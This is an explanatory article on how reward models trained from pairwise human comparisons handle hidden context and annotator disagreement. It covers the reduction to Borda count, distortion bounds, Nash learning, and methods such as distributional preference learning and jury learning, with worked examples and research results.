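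The Bradley–Terry model assumes that an answer has the same score for every annotator in every situation, and it treats disagreement as random error. If A and B are the only answers and 60% of annotators choose A, the model learns a gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. It learns the same gap whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 60% of askers firmly need A and 40% firmly need B. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say the scores describe a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

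*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a preference label but isn't among the reward model's inputs. It could be the asker's income, the annotator's identity, the rule the annotator was following or the day of the week. The mathematics is the same whether the missing fact is about the asker or the annotator.

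### Why the scores follow Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Applied to preference labels, the rule ranks each answer by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers picked uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score.

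The idea of the proof is that, at the best-fitting scores, no small change improves the fit. For each answer this requires:

sum of its predicted shares against all rivals = sum of its observed shares against all rivals

If B won more often than A overall, the model must give B the higher score. If A's score were at least as high, the formula would predict at least as many wins for A as for B, which would contradict the observed totals.

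For an invented example, imagine a question with three possible answers. In 60% of cases the hidden context makes A better than B and B better than C. In the other 40%, B is better than C and C is better than A. If annotators always choose the better answer for the case they have in mind, the shares are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
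| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B has the highest total, so the reward model ranks B first. With C's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model therefore predicts that 42% of annotators will choose A over B, although 60% do.

B may be a reasonable choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas A is the worst answer in 40% of cases. But nobody decided to prefer a safe compromise to the majority's favourite. The result also depends on including C, which is nobody's favourite. Without C, A would win.

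The scores also depend on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would get the higher score even though nobody's preferences had changed. In practice, annotators often see only two answers to each request, as they did for HelpSteer3-Preference, and the reward model has to generalise from similar requests. The theorem shows what such training tends towards under ideal conditions, but it doesn't predict the ranking for every request.

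Under Borda count, people can also benefit from misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, so A would win. A paid annotator has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have one.

### How much people prefer an answer

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose A is worth 1 to the 60% and −10 to the 40%, while B is worth 0.9 to the 60% and 1 to the 40%. A still wins by 60 to 40, but the averages are far apart:

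average value of A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

average value of B = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This spares them a slight annoyance, but a poorer student who doesn't hear about the grants may miss the chance to attend college.

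More data of the same kind can't always solve this. In one of the paper's proofs, one answer is worth 0 to every user. A second answer is worth 3 to half of the users and −1 to the rest, so it is better on average. If the values are instead 1 and −3, the second answer is worse on average. Users split 50–50 between the answers in both cases, so no method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

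Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently, under mild conditions the reward model ranks answers by their average value. Ordinary carelessness may therefore do little harm, but a need that makes one answer much better or worse can change the order.

Averages give great weight to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. Averaging also relies on everyone having a settled preference, which research on non-attitudes gives reason to doubt.

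### The cost of learning from comparisons

These examples assume that people always choose the answer they value more. Real choices are less consistent, and how inconsistent they are partly reflects how strongly people prefer one answer. If each person in the A-and-B example chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own values as scores, the 60% would choose A only about half the time because they barely prefer it. The 40% would almost never choose A, so B would win 69% of the comparisons.

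Gölz and colleagues calculated how much average value can still be lost when people choose in this way. Their measure, distortion, is the average value of the best possible result divided by the average value of the result a method produces, in the worst case. Values run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

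(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5. A case close to this limit is one where about 2.5% of users value a special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50, although the special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other. A method that uses only these comparisons has to guess which answer is the special one.

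When each user gives only one comparison, the limit applies to every method. If each user gives several, and the data include which comparisons came from the same user, a method could in principle find the small group whose choices follow a pattern. This is another reason to keep annotator codes.

Standard preference training has a worse guarantee than the limit, while an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback matches the limit. Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. The gap between the two methods can widen when training must keep the chatbot close to its original version, which is the usual practice. The worst case for standard training then grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee it has without this requirement.

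These are worst cases and don't measure how much value any real assistant loses. Nash learning also doesn't restore the missing information about intensity. If people always choose the answer they value more, Nash learning picks A in the example where A's average is −3.4, because A wins the vote.

### Methods that keep more of the disagreement

Researchers have proposed several ways to train models without reducing disagreement to a single label or score. Some of this work belongs to perspectivism, an approach that treats differences between annotators as information to keep and model. The methods differ in what a project has to record:

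| Method | What the data must contain | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Only the choices | A range of scores for each answer |
| Models of individual annotators | A code for each annotator and enough labels from each | A predicted label from each annotator |
| Jury learning | Each annotator's labels and characteristics | The verdict of a chosen mix of annotators |
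| Training on label distributions | All the labels for each item | The share of annotators expected to choose each label |

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context, meaning information that affects people's judgments but is missing from the data. One version gives each answer an average score and a spread, and a large spread suggests hidden context.

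The researchers tested their method on Anthropic's early preference data, in which annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model wasn't given the standard that applied to each pair, but the method detected that information was missing. It estimated that the visible text explained 53% of the variation in scores when the two kinds of label were combined, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

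The team then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. Another version of the distributional model did so in 32% of pairs when it used average scores, but in 13% when it scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

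The experiment hid the context more thoroughly than the original data did. In the original data, a reward model could often predict from the request which standard applied, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the pairs by the opposite standard. The method also can't identify the missing fact or recover how strong the preferences were, since the comparisons never recorded this. Pitis and colleagues object that a range of scores doesn't settle which answer is preferred. They would rather state or infer the context and then judge the answers within it.

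**Models of individual annotators.** Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a classifier on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Like the model Orlikowski's team later tested, it had a shared part and a separate part for each annotator. It predicted each annotator's label, and the majority vote of these predictions matched the real majority labels slightly better than a classifier trained directly on those labels did (F1 of 59.5 versus 57.3). Training took only about two minutes longer. Disagreement among the predicted labels also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty did.

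On a second dataset, with 82 annotators, the method did worse than the ordinary classifier for four of six emotions. Some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 texts, too few for the method to learn their habits. When the team kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the method did better for four of the six emotions, though most of the differences were small.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) deals with sparse labels by grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group one output. This requires only anonymous annotator codes. Across 13 hate speech datasets, mostly in African languages, the best version averaged an F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels.

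The isiZulu data account for much of that gap. Training on majority labels scored 21.0, about what a program would get by giving every post the same label, while the new method scored 89.7. But all three isiZulu annotators had agreed on 81% of the posts, so majority voting could not have discarded enough information to explain the difference. Training on majority labels probably failed for some other reason. Without isiZulu, the new method averages 72.6 and majority labels 64.6, still a clear improvement.

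Both teams scored their classifiers' final answers against the majority vote. Their results show that keeping individual labels can help a classifier predict the majority, but they don't show that the final answer serves the minority any better.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the people who run a classifier decide whose judgments count. A moderator might ask for a jury of six women and six men, with half of the seats for Black jurors. The program picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new comment and combines the predictions. It repeats this with other matching juries and reports a typical verdict.

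Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications. A program predicted each juror's ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. The changed classifications show that the choice of jury affects the verdict, but they don't show that the new verdicts were better. Because the program models individuals, it doesn't assume that all women or all Black annotators think alike. It still needs annotators' personal details, and keeping such records creates privacy risks.

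**Training on label distributions.** A model can also learn to predict that, say, 40% of annotators will call a text ironic. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted either these shares or individual annotators' labels. The competition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference, so the results may not carry over to safety or preference labels.

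The three best systems predicted individual labels first, then calculated the share of each label. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Such examples greatly improved the winning system, while demographic details made almost no difference to it. Some smaller models benefited from details such as nationality.

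Individual annotators' labels remained difficult to predict when there were many annotators. The irony data had 506 annotators, and the winning system got 28.9% of their labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Errors were much lower on the paraphrase data, where the same four people had labelled all 500 pairs and explained each choice. The competition tested systems only on annotators whose earlier labels were available, so it didn't measure how well the systems would predict a new annotator's labels.

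### One answer or several

Critics can fairly object that these methods postpone aggregation without avoiding it, since a moderation system has to show or hide a comment and a chatbot has to send some reply. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe their method as delaying aggregation "until the final stage", and Belay and colleagues end with a vote among their groups. Gordon and colleagues accept that no classifier can please everyone and that somebody has to choose whose judgment prevails.

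Postponing the choice still has advantages. A platform that knows 40% of annotators would object to a comment can send it to a human moderator or apply a stricter rule on a forum for children. It can calculate the majority from the individual labels whenever it needs to, and it can change the rule later without paying for new labels. If it had kept only the majority, it could not recover the individual labels.

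A system can sometimes avoid choosing one answer for everybody. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a case with two answers and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed policy, including a random mix, gives users an average value of 0.5. A system that knows each user's type can raise that average to 1 by giving each user the answer they value.

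One training method is designed for users who belong to several overlapping groups, such as older people and parents. It learns from one comparison per user and guarantees every group a result at least as good as the worst-case limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, the method can come close to the best result for that group. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case limit doesn't improve.

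Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the group each method served worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Serving a random coffee gave 1.12, so on average the worst-served group fared worse under a single policy learned for everyone than under random choice. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played different kinds of reader and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.07 with their method and 1.36 with Nash learning.

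Neither test used real people's judgments of AI answers. The researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings, and they had seen some of the coffee data before choosing the groups. The method also requires knowing each user's group, both during training and when answering that user, so it is of little help with anonymous users or with a public comment that everyone sees in the same form.

Knowing the context doesn't always add much. In the example where A averages −3.4 and B averages 0.94, giving A to the 60% and B to the 40% raises the average to 1. Nearly all of the improvement over giving everyone A comes from switching to B, which a system could do without knowing anything about the individual user if it knew how much the answers were worth.

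In practice, a system will often have only a guess about the context. Let *q* be the chance that a user belongs to the 40% for whom A is harmful. A is the better choice only if its small advantage for the others outweighs that risk:

0.1 × (1 − q) > 11 × q

This holds only when *q* is below about 0.9%. The system should therefore give B to almost everyone whose needs are uncertain. To work that out, it needs the values 0.1 and 11 as well as the context, and a dataset of comparisons may contain neither.
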